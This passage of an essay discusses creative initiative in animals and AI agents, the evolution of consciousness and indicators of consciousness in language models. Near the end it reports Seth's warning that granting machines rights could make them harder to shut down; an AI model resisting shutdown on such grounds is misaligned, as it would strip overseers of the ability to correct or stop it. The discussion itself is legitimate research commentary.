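Choosing a goal depends on already wanting something. A student may choose medicine because she wants to help people and earn a good living, but she didn't choose to want those things. An essay in Aeon, which also treats creativity and autonomy as separate capacities, recounts a related argument by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He held that people can tell what matters in a situation because their bodies shape what they can do and their needs connect their projects. He concluded that machines without bodies and needs would never match people. If he was right about people, human initiative depends on drives that evolved, and the question for engineers is whether training can produce something that serves the same purpose.

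Premise 1 also requires more than most jobs do. An accountant or a programmer works towards goals set by a client or manager, so a system that reliably chose its own subgoals could take over much of that work while its owners chose the goals. It would need to choose goals itself to replace company founders, leading scientists and others who decide what everyone else works on. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for a system that competes with people at everything, but much weaker for one that does most paid work.

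### Crows, primates and play

The best-known case of an inventive animal is a crow named Betty. Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put food in a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive crows a straight wire and a hooked one (*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, 2002). After the other bird took the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled the bucket up. The researchers then provided only straight wire, and she made a hook in nine of ten trials. Betty's achievement was finding a way to solve a problem that the researchers had set.

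Christian Rutz and colleagues later cast doubt on how new her behaviour was. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016), they reported that wild-caught crows also bend pliable plant stems when making tools. Betty came from the wild too, so she may have applied a familiar technique to an unfamiliar material. That would still be creative in Boden's sense of combining, but less remarkable than inventing the hook from scratch.

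For *Social intelligence, innovation, and enhanced brain size in primates* (2002), Simon Reader and Kevin Laland compared species by searching about a thousand published articles on primates, where they found 533 reports of innovation, such as a new way of getting food. For each species, they divided the combined size of the neocortex and striatum, brain regions involved in learning and planning, by the size of the brainstem. After correcting for how much each species had been studied, they found that innovation was more frequent in species with a higher ratio. The counts are rough because observers judge what is new and may notice it more readily in chimpanzees than in lemurs. Still, the counts suggest that primate species differ by degrees in how often they innovate.

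Many innovations follow a food shortage or some other hardship, in which case the animal's circumstances have more or less set the goal. Play is better evidence of initiative. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt, in *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), counted behaviour as play only if it met five conditions:

- It does not fully serve its usual purpose at the time.
- It is spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
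- It differs from the serious version, for example by being exaggerated or incomplete.
- The animal repeats it, but not rigidly.
- The animal is well fed, healthy and free of stress when it begins.

The last condition rules out most cases in which an urgent need sets the goal. Ravens that slide down a snowbank and climb back up to do it again meet all five conditions, as do many young mammals, so plenty of animals start things unprompted. Only people seem to pursue a goal of their own choosing for months or years, and to change it along the way when they learn that something else matters more. How rare initiative is in nature therefore depends on whether the word means starting something unprompted or this longer pursuit.

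### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied to this objection in his 1950 paper. He answered the claim that machines can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from what they had been taught. He also rejected the claim that machines can never surprise people, saying that they often surprised him because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He thought the objection appealed to people who assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

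Surprise alone is a weak test of creative initiative, since the weather also surprises people. Turing gave a stronger reply when he described a child machine whose teacher would often not know what was going on inside it. Developers of language models often don't know this about their models either, because nobody writes the steps a trained model uses to solve a particular problem.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of creative initiative in AI agents. The researchers put thirteen agents in a simulated world and later asked them to throw a block onto a tall spire without climbing anything. Six had already discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, because the block keeps the speed of the jump. The researchers had built the simulator but didn't know it allowed this, so they could not have told the agents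 to do it.

Lovelace's word "originate" can also mean to begin something, and Turing didn't address that meaning in his replies. A program does nothing until someone starts it. So her objection fails as an argument against machine creativity, but whether machines can take initiative is still a fair question.

Some people have a deeper reason for doubt. They think real creativity isn't a mechanical process. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, argues that nobody who accepts unguided evolution should believe this, because it means a blind process built every part of human thought out of physical parts, one small step at a time. If creativity also needed a non-physical ingredient, that ingredient would have to affect bodies enough for natural selection to use it, yet so little that physicists had never detected it in any experiment, a combination Masley finds bizarre.

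This is a strong argument against the claim that matter can never be creative. It is weaker against someone like Edward Lee, who accepts that brains are physical but doubts that they are digital. Like Moravec's comparison with flight, it supports a claim about what is possible, but not about when it will happen.

### How original AI output is

Psychologists measure one part of creativity, divergent thinking, by asking for many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as unlike each other as possible. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar contexts. It takes the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs, and calculates

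score = 100 × average of (1 − cos *θ*)

where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors in a pair. Naming "cat" and "dog" lowers the score, while "cat" and "treaty" raise it.

Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared several models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 beat the average person. But the more creative half of the people averaged higher than every model, and the top tenth scored higher still. Newer models may well do better, though a high score on a word game is only weak evidence of useful ideas.

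The models also repeated themselves. GPT-4 included "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, whereas even the most common words appeared in only about 1% of people's lists. Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

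Sameness among AI ideas matters little to someone who wants one good metaphor, but it matters more to people who hope to get a thousand different research ideas by running a thousand copies of a model. Judging ideas one at a time can't reveal the sameness, so *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in human papers. It also cites evidence that models reviewing papers focus too little on novelty compared with expert reviewers. AI systems that judged each other's ideas might therefore not correct the sameness.

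The most careful test of AI research ideas involved carrying them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea about language models, without saying whether it came from an expert or an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers. Other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers gave the bare ideas in an earlier study.

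| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored well above the human ones at first, but their scores fell significantly more on every measure once the ideas were carried out. They ended up lower, but with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, the final difference could be chance. The experts who judged the ideas before they were carried out were poor at predicting the results, so an impressive proposal is weak evidence of creativity, whether it comes from a person or an AI system. The AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the experiment doesn't show how models from late 2026 would do.

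### Proofs, research questions and an enzyme

Open mathematical problems are a good test of creativity because there is no known answer to copy and experts can check a proposed solution, but they don't test initiative well, since whoever posed the problem has already decided it is worth solving.

It can be hard to tell even whether a solution is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, explained that the model had searched the literature and found published solutions he hadn't known about, which was useful but didn't produce new solutions.

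OpenAI made a far larger claim a year later, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes this check is very likely correct, provided that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The check doesn't show whether the theorem is new or whether it matters. Even if most of the proofs are correct, mathematicians will need time to judge the value of the results, and value is half of the definition of creativity.

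Research is harder to score, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases can't support a general rule, but in both the agents failed at choosing subgoals, even though people had supplied the question.

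It can be hard to say who took the initiative in a discovery. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

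If the group is right, people had chosen the goal and done much of the groundwork before Claude was involved. Claude could still have made a creative contribution by seeing something in the findings that the group had missed, as a student can solve a problem her supervisor chose. The phrase "helped discover" fits this case and almost any other division of the work. To settle the question, someone would have to find out who first thought the system worth studying, what the researchers told Claude, and when the decisive hypothesis first appeared.

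### Agents left without a task

Agents can run all night without a person, but a program has to keep prompting them. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user has been away for more than half an hour. It picks its own task from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and it is not allowed to publish anything, make payments or do irreversible damage. Most of the initiative here is the developers', because a timer starts the agent and they decided what kinds of task it may choose.

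A loop that sends an AI agent only the word "continue" keeps it running, somewhat as hunger and boredom keep an animal from lying still, but gives it no information about what to do. If the agent pursues a goal, that goal must come from the model, its starting instructions or its surroundings. Researchers can find out which by keeping the loop the same and changing each of the other three separately.

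In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run. In one, o3 began with ant colonies, proposed adding a chemical signal that repels ants to an algorithm based on their trails, wrote the code and checked it for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature every time. The prompt can't explain these differences because it was the same for every model, and Szeider attributes the patterns to training. He used settings that allow little randomness, which may have made a model's three runs more alike, but Grok 4 did something different in each run under a similar setting.

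Most models did far less when there was work to do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. The files included things that needed attention, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs with open instructions such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records 97% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19% of runs. When given an explicit task, they produced something in 86% of runs.

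In about a third of the open runs, the agents said they needed an instruction. They had no way to ask for one, so some of their apparent passivity may have been a reasonable attempt to check before acting. Most of the models were also small or old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception when a slightly more pointed prompt told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. It worked on at least one of the pending matters in 87% of its runs, compared with 3% for the other nine models. But in 35% of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, so its initiative was useful but its work needed checking.

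Companies also train and instruct assistants to wait for orders. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that could talk to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. At first they mostly reacted to messages and started little themselves. The software's default instructions had told them that they had no independent goals and should stay silent when idle. The project's developers also blamed machinery that was inadequate for long, self-directed work, and a world in which agents had almost no way to earn money. An agent's silence under such instructions is poor evidence that the model can't take initiative.

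Whether a model chooses goals well is a further question. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. No one told the players which potions to learn, and a surprise test at the end covered all of them. The researchers measured how evenly players spread their choices by the entropy

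*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion *i*. *H* is zero if a player always picks the same potion and 1.79 if all six get equal shares. People averaged 1.67, which is what they would have scored by dividing their time equally among about 5.3 potions.

Most of the models spread their choices less than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find a recipe that worked and brew it repeatedly, which gave them a higher success rate than people during the game, but their scores fell sharply on the surprise test. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose more like people and got nearly everything right on the test, so language models don't inevitably choose narrowly. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and asking it to reason reduced the drop in its score somewhat. Molinaro and colleagues also found that runs of one model varied much less than people did. That comparison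 is a little unfair, because fifty runs of one model are more like one person playing on fifty days than like fifty people.

Cloos and colleagues left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An automated loop sent each agent the message "Begin" and then told it to continue whenever it stopped. The ones that discovered how to throw objects mid-jump are the liveliest AI agents so far. One agent built a hoop and played a kind of basketball, then used the rock to bowl at cubes. Another cancelled its juggling record when it worked out that the cubes had never left its hands, and tried again under stricter rules. Sometimes an agent declared that it was resting and answered each prompt with a full stop.

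When the researchers later asked for as many objects as possible on top of the spire, these agents averaged 10.3, while newcomers averaged 3.5. They did better because of what they had learned and written in their notes. After the researchers deleted every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the spire. The notes also preserved false beliefs. One agent built worse towers because it had written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them.

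Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour has the features of play and can't be mere repetition of training examples, since the island was new to them. The agents' learning supports the second claim. The source of their urge to play is less clear, because a starting file described the agent as curious and easily bored, and a language model can continue such a character from similar ones in the fiction it was trained on.

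But the character and the loop can't be the whole explanation, because weaker models had both and did much less with them. An AI judge that scored the transcripts for signs of play rated Opus 4.7 about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. The loop keeps an agent going, but how much initiative it shows depends largely on the model. The agents' goals stayed small. One agent spent the second half of its thirty hours laying out a different pattern on the ground every hour, such as stars or constellations. The researchers reset the island each hour, so nothing the agents built could last longer than that.

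## When consciousness evolved, and whether initiative depends on it

The agents that bowled with a rock on a simulated island behaved like curious animals, but that doesn't show they felt curious. Some sceptics think the difference is decisive for premise 1 of the slow-evolution argument, because they believe initiative comes from conscious experience. If they are right, engineers will have to build consciousness before they can build a general competitor, so it matters how hard consciousness was to evolve.

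### Experience, access, self-awareness and intelligence

Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences, from access consciousness, in which many parts of a mind can use a piece of information, for example to plan, remember or speak. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that these two concepts may still describe two aspects of one thing in the brain. Nobody knows whether either ever occurs without the other.

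Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they respond accurately to objects there. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey studied this condition, called blindsight, in Helen, a monkey who could still guide her movements well by sight after surgeons removed her visual cortex. So a brain can do a good deal with visual information, apparently without any experience of seeing. But blindsight doesn't separate experience from access, because patients also can't describe the objects they respond to.

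Self-awareness is a separate capacity. Researchers often test for it by putting a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. Great apes, dolphins and some members of the crow family have passed, and so has a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse. An animal that fails may still feel pain, because feeling pain doesn't seem to require a concept of oneself.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, defines intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means". He writes that intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness is mostly about being. He thinks people confuse the two because they have both, and that fluent language makes the mistake easier. As far as he knows, nobody has claimed that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, is conscious, although its internals are rather similar to a language model's.

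### A test based on learning

Animals can't describe their experiences, so researchers who want to know when consciousness evolved need some other sign of it. In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) propose unlimited associative learning as that sign. An animal with this ability can learn to associate a practically endless range of things with reward or harm.

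A honeybee might find sugar on blue flowers with yellow spots, but none on plain blue or plain yellow ones. To meet the criterion, the bee must learn the whole pattern, not just its parts. The pattern must also be new to the bee, so that neither a reflex nor earlier experience explains its response. Finally, the bee must be able to build on what it has learned, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. If a striped gate regularly comes before the spotted flower, the bee should start flying towards striped gates, even though the gate has never held sugar.

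Learning whole patterns takes more than adding up the values of their parts. Suppose that feature A alone means harm and feature B alone means harm, but the two together mean food. An animal that simply adds values has to learn

v(A) < 0 and v(B) < 0, so v(A) + v(B) < 0

and will therefore avoid the food. It also has far less to learn about. Ten features that can each take five forms give only 50 separate facts, but 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, whole patterns. Bronfman and colleagues report that the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only ever learned about features separately, and that the sea slug *Aplysia* can only strengthen or weaken responses it already has.

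Bronfman and colleagues link this kind of learning to consciousness using a method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life by listing features that scientists agree living things have and then looking for one capacity that requires them all. Their similar list for consciousness includes binding separate features into one percept, holding that percept for a time, valuing it differently as the body's needs change, and telling the effects of one's own movements from events in the world. They argue that a brain needs all of these for unlimited associative learning, so an evolved animal that learns this way is very probably conscious. An animal that can't may be conscious too. Newborn babies, for example, don't yet learn this way, but they have the brain structures that evolved for it.

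There is little evidence from people. If the proposal is right, nobody should be able to learn in this way about things they don't consciously perceive. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book on the subject, describes an experiment in which people learned to fear pictures that appeared too briefly for them to see. So people can learn about new and complex patterns without noticing them. The only part of this kind of learning not shown was second-order conditioning, and Birch knew of no experiment that had looked for it with such stimuli.

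The evidence from animals has a similar gap. Honeybees have learned new visual patterns in one experiment and shown second-order conditioning with smells in another, but Birch found that nobody had tested them for the whole combination. Ginsburg and Jablonka had counted abilities such as navigation and learning about numbers as indirect evidence. Birch considers their proposal promising but very tentative, and doubts that there is yet enough evidence to say bees have the full ability.

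### When the first experiences occurred

On the learning criterion, all vertebrates, many arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and some molluscs are conscious. Bronfman and colleagues infer that this kind of learning evolved separately in vertebrates and arthropods in the middle of the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. They think it evolved in molluscs such as octopuses some 250 million years later.

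Feinberg and Mallatt (2013), in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, reached a similar date by looking at brains. Their sign of consciousness is a set of neural maps, in which neighbouring nerve cells respond to neighbouring parts of the body or the visual scene. All living vertebrates have such maps, so their common ancestor, which lived before 520 million years ago, probably had them too. They suggest that vision may have been the first conscious sense. Their later paper *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* adds arthropods and cephalopods, the group of molluscs that includes octopuses, and dates consciousness in all three groups to between 540 and 500 million years ago. For cephalopods, that is much earlier than the learning criterion suggests. *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* puts the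 first cephalopod fossils at about 490 million years ago, but fossil shells don't show how well the animals learned.

*Gut consciousness* argues that the nerves of the gut have an ancient and partly independent role in experience. It calls a Cambrian origin of consciousness the prevailing view and finds no worked-out account of an earlier origin. However, some people attribute consciousness to every living thing, or even to all matter, which would make it at least as old as life.

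The agreement on the Cambrian is weaker evidence than it seems, because fast movement, good eyes and centralised brains all appeared at about that time. Researchers who choose any of them as the sign of consciousness will get roughly the same date, even if none of them is a good sign. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) argues that evolutionary reasoning can't provide an independent foundation here. Researchers have to test theories of consciousness mainly on people and other living animals, and a date for the origin of consciousness is only as reliable as the theory behind it.

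Some researchers put the origin much later. Humphrey thinks that only birds and mammals have phenomenal consciousness. Mammals evolved over 200 million years ago and birds about 150 million years ago, so consciousness would still be very old on his view. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks that even non-human mammals may have only "pre-conscious" states, because they lack the large prefrontal areas that expanded during human evolution. He declines to speculate about animals other than mammals.

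### Why an old and common trait can't explain a rare one

If consciousness goes back about 500 million years, more than 99.9% of its history passed before *Homo sapiens* appeared. It would also be very common, since biologists have named over a million species of arthropod alone. Nearly all of these animals lack anything like human-level initiative, the ability to choose a goal of one's own and pursue it for months or years, so consciousness can't be what sets people apart.

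Consciousness could still be necessary for initiative, just as oxygen is necessary for fire but doesn't explain why one house in a street burned down. Human initiative might require consciousness together with something rarer, such as language or a very large brain. In that case, the sceptic has to show that the rarer ingredient is hard to build, and can't use the rarity of human minds as evidence that consciousness is hard to build.

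Consciousness was also not especially slow to evolve once there were animals. It appeared within perhaps a hundred million years of the first animals, after a much longer period without any, and on most of these accounts it evolved more than once.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, separate basic experience from the imagination they attribute to birds and mammals, and from the human ability to think with symbols. A sceptic might reply, along these lines, that human consciousness is a different kind because people can reflect on their own lives. But researchers can test for imagination and symbolic thought without settling whether experience accompanies them, so an argument that machines will lack these abilities needs evidence about what machines can do.

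LeDoux's view fits the sceptical argument better than the others. If full consciousness arose only in the human lineage, it may be as recent as human initiative. But a larger prefrontal cortex would also have improved planning and memory, so we couldn't tell from the timing whether initiative came from consciousness or from better planning.

### The case that initiative needs feeling

An animal that feels hungry has a reason of its own to look for food. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, the evolution of consciousness created "a new realm of goals", because animals began to act to satisfy felt needs. They also think animals with open-ended learning find exploring pleasant in itself, since it leads to useful knowledge. If so, feeling could explain why a well-fed raven slides down a snowbank for fun.

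Feelings can also guide action better than the body's immediate condition does. When a thirsty antelope drinks, it feels relief many minutes before the water restores its salt balance, so it can leave a dangerous waterhole early. A badly injured animal may feel no pain while it flees.

Animals also have to weigh needs that have nothing obvious in common, such as food and safety. Fitch and colleagues describe a proposal by Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch that feeling good or bad gives animals a common scale for comparing these needs. A hermit crab that finds an empty shell is flexible about whether to leave its old one, depending on the circumstances. Nematodes also make trade-offs, but so rigidly that Brown and Birch see no need to suppose that the worms feel anything.

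The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued for decades that decisions depend on feelings, and that feelings depend on the brain's sense of the body's internal state. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient, Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he showed little emotion, made disastrous decisions, and lost his job and savings. Damasio concluded that, with reasoning alone, Elliot could not tell which options mattered.

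Elliot's case is good evidence that an emotional system does something general intelligence can't do alone. But his injury affected both his feelings and the brain mechanisms that assign value to options, so we can't tell from his case which of them he needed to make decisions.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by the material it occurs in. Hunger results from a lack of food, draws attention to anything edible, and makes eating rewarding. On this view, a machine in a state with the same causes and effects would be hungry. A more cautious reply is that such a machine would look for food whether or not it felt anything, which is enough for an argument about competition.

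Software can already use a common currency. A simple program might give each possible action the value

V = *w*₁ × food + *w*₂ × safety + *w*₃ × new information

raise *w*₁ when supplies run low, and choose the action with the highest value. If *w*₃ is above zero, the program will sometimes explore when it needs nothing. This is far cruder than a crab's brain, let alone a person's, so it doesn't show that engineers can reproduce human motivation. But it does show that setting priorities and exploring don't always require feeling.

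Even if feeling has a function in animals, something else might be able to do the same job. Feathers help birds fly, but bats fly without them. Bronfman and colleagues treat unlimited associative learning as sufficient for consciousness in evolved animals, but not in artificial systems. Their theory therefore allows that a machine could learn in the same open-ended way and feel nothing.

Someone who thinks that experience has no effect on behaviour can't argue that machines will lack initiative because they lack experience. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Fitch and colleagues point out that if zombies are possible, experience makes no difference to behaviour, and natural selection can't have favoured it. They think that experience probably does have functions. A sceptic about machine initiative must also claim that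 one of those functions is essential to initiative and that no unconscious mechanism can perform it. Biologists have not established either claim. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) treats the view that consciousness matters for behaviour as only a working hypothesis, and acknowledges that some theorists consider consciousness unnecessary for most behaviour.

### Seth's argument about life

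Seth argues that AI systems on ordinary digital computers are unlikely ever to be conscious. He argues against computational functionalism, the claim that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Functionalism in general is broader, because it allows that consciousness might depend on a kind of organisation that isn't computational.

He begins by arguing that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of, whereas a program does the same thing on any suitable machine. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism. A silicon part that replaced such a neuron perfectly would need a metabolism too. Timing also matters in a living brain, whereas an algorithm stays the same even if a million years pass between two steps.

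Seth proposes that consciousness depends on life. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions, and its most important predictions are about the body. It has to keep heart rate, blood oxygen and the like within safe limits, and emotions are how this regulation feels. Because the regulation extends to the chemistry of each cell, he doubts that software can have it. He adds that simulating something doesn't normally produce it; a simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't make anything wet.

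He says that he has no conclusive argument, that his view is in the minority, and that he hasn't ruled out artificial consciousness. Hinton, by contrast, believes that conscious machines already exist.

Even if Seth is right about consciousness, his argument doesn't show that machines will lack initiative, and he doesn't claim that it does. A simulated storm leaves the ground dry, but a computed chess move is a real chess move, and a computed business plan can take real customers. Computation can also do the job of one of his own examples, the governor of an old steam engine, which regulates speed with spinning weights and a valve, without computing anything. Seth says that doing this by computation would be hopelessly inefficient, but modern engines have electronic controllers that regulate speed that way.

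The sceptical conclusion depends on both Seth's claim that digital machines can't feel and the separate claim that initiative needs feeling. Damasio's work and Jablonka and Ginsburg's theory give the second claim some support in animals, but none of this work shows that it holds for every possible system.

### A rival that feels nothing

Suppose an AI system opens a restaurant across the street from one that a woman has run for twenty years. It chooses the site, designs the menu, hires the cooks and wins most of her customers. Even if the system has no conscious experience, her revenue falls as much as it would if the new owner were a person who loved cooking.

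People have lost a great deal to competitors that presumably felt nothing. In the 1840s, the microbe that causes potato blight destroyed much of Ireland's main food crop, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. The microbe competed with people by consuming the potatoes they needed, which required no ambition.

Whether the rival has feelings could matter in other ways. If a person had opened the new restaurant, that person would have gained some of what the woman lost. An unfeeling system can't enjoy its success, so any benefit has to go to its owners, workers or customers. Some customers might avoid it because they want to deal with someone who cares about them, which would give people an advantage in work such as counselling. But that advantage would depend on what customers believed about the system. Seth thinks people may be unable to stop feeling that some machines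 are conscious, even when they know the machines aren't. He also warns that giving such machines rights may make them harder to shut down.

The thought experiment assumes that an unfeeling system could do everything the human owner does, which the sceptic denies, so it can't show that such a system is possible. It does show that consciousness affects how much people lose mainly by affecting what a rival can do. Someone who thinks consciousness protects people from competition therefore needs to name a task that no unfeeling system could perform.

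### Indicators of consciousness in AI systems

A language model's own reports are poor evidence of experience, because it has learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe theirs. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking at how AI systems work instead. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts, they derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against them. They drew on five theories:

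- Recurrent processing theory links experience to signals that loop back to earlier stages of processing.
- In global workspace theory, specialised processes compete for a small shared workspace, and whatever gets into it becomes available to all of them.
- Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states.
- In attention schema theory, a system has a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control that attention.
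- Predictive processing treats perception as the correction of predictions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Butlin and colleagues considered this a general framework for cognition and not an indicator that could stand alone.

"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023) concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with many of the indicators of consciousness. The report doesn't cover the agents of 2026.

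Applying the indicators takes judgment. For example, a language model's signals flow only forward while it calculates one token, but that token then becomes part of its next input, and researchers can disagree about whether this counts as a loop. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out a deeper limit of the method, which is that Butlin and colleagues adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. If Seth is right, a digital system could have all 14 indicators and still feel nothing. In a 2025 follow-up, Butlin and colleagues argued that researchers could extend the method to theories that don't assume computational functionalism.

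*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an attempt to include disagreement about what consciousness is in the calculation. The model has 206 indicators, and experts estimate how likely it is that a given AI system has each of them. The model then calculates a probability of consciousness under each of several "stances", or views of what consciousness is, and averages the results, weighting each stance by how credible it seems. Suppose a computational stance gives an AI system a 40% chance of being conscious and a biological stance gives it none. If the two seem equally credible, the average is 20%. Someone who gives the computational stance 80% of the weight gets 32% from the same evidence about the system. Such figures help show how a person's assumptions affect the answer, but they don't measure consciousness directly.

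### A workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reported something closer to direct evidence for one of these theories. People can describe, control and reason with only a small part of what goes on in their brains (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). The researchers looked for a similar division inside a language model.

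Gurnee and colleagues used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average effect of a language model's internal activity on its eventual output across many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The researchers argue that these concepts form a privileged set that the model can report, reason with and use flexibly, while most of its processing stays automatic. The set occurs in a band of layers in the middle of the network.

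Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory for the human brain, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), one of the outside commentaries that Anthropic invited. They say that they had several exchanges with an Anthropic researcher in late May and early June, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. The work therefore received informed criticism before publication, but this isn't the same as an independent team repeating the experiments.

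The findings concern access consciousness. If they hold up, parts of a language model share information somewhat as parts of a human brain do. Whether that amounts to experience depends on the theory of consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness is nothing more than a global workspace will take the result as evidence that the model is conscious, while Seth could accept every measurement and still deny that the model feels anything.

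A workspace matters for competition because an agent that can hold a plan in mind and use it for many purposes is better placed to carry out a long project, whether or not it has experiences. Researchers could test whether initiative depends on a workspace by suppressing the representations in it in agents that have no assigned task, then counting how many projects they still start. A drop would be evidence that initiative depends on access to information, but it wouldn't show that initiative depends on feeling.

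## Whether human-level intelligence was slow and rare to evolve

If consciousness is old and widespread, premise 2 of the slow-evolution argument has to rest on something that people have and other animals lack. The usual candidate is human-level intelligence, which biologists who discuss its rarity generally define as the ability to build a technological civilisation. This is only a rough substitute for creative initiative, but we can't tell from skulls and stone tools whether an animal chose its own goals.

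### Slow, rare and late

A trait was slow to evolve if it took a long time once its evolution had begun, rare if few lineages evolved it, and late if it appeared recently in the history of life. A trait can be any one of these without the others. C4 photosynthesis, a way of capturing carbon dioxide that helps maize and sugar cane grow in hot, dry places, appeared only in about the last 35 million years, but more than sixty plant lineages evolved it separately. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen probably evolved only once, well over two billion years ago. A late trait need not have been slow, because its evolution may have begun late.

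Human-level intelligence certainly evolved late, and the next section covers whether that is evidence that it was difficult to evolve. Whether it was also rare and slow to evolve depends on what we count and when we start measuring.

### The case that it is rare

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson (1964) argued in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* that people arose through so many special circumstances that nothing similar was likely to exist elsewhere within our reach. He thought new discoveries made these circumstances look "even more appallingly unique" (quoted in Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*).

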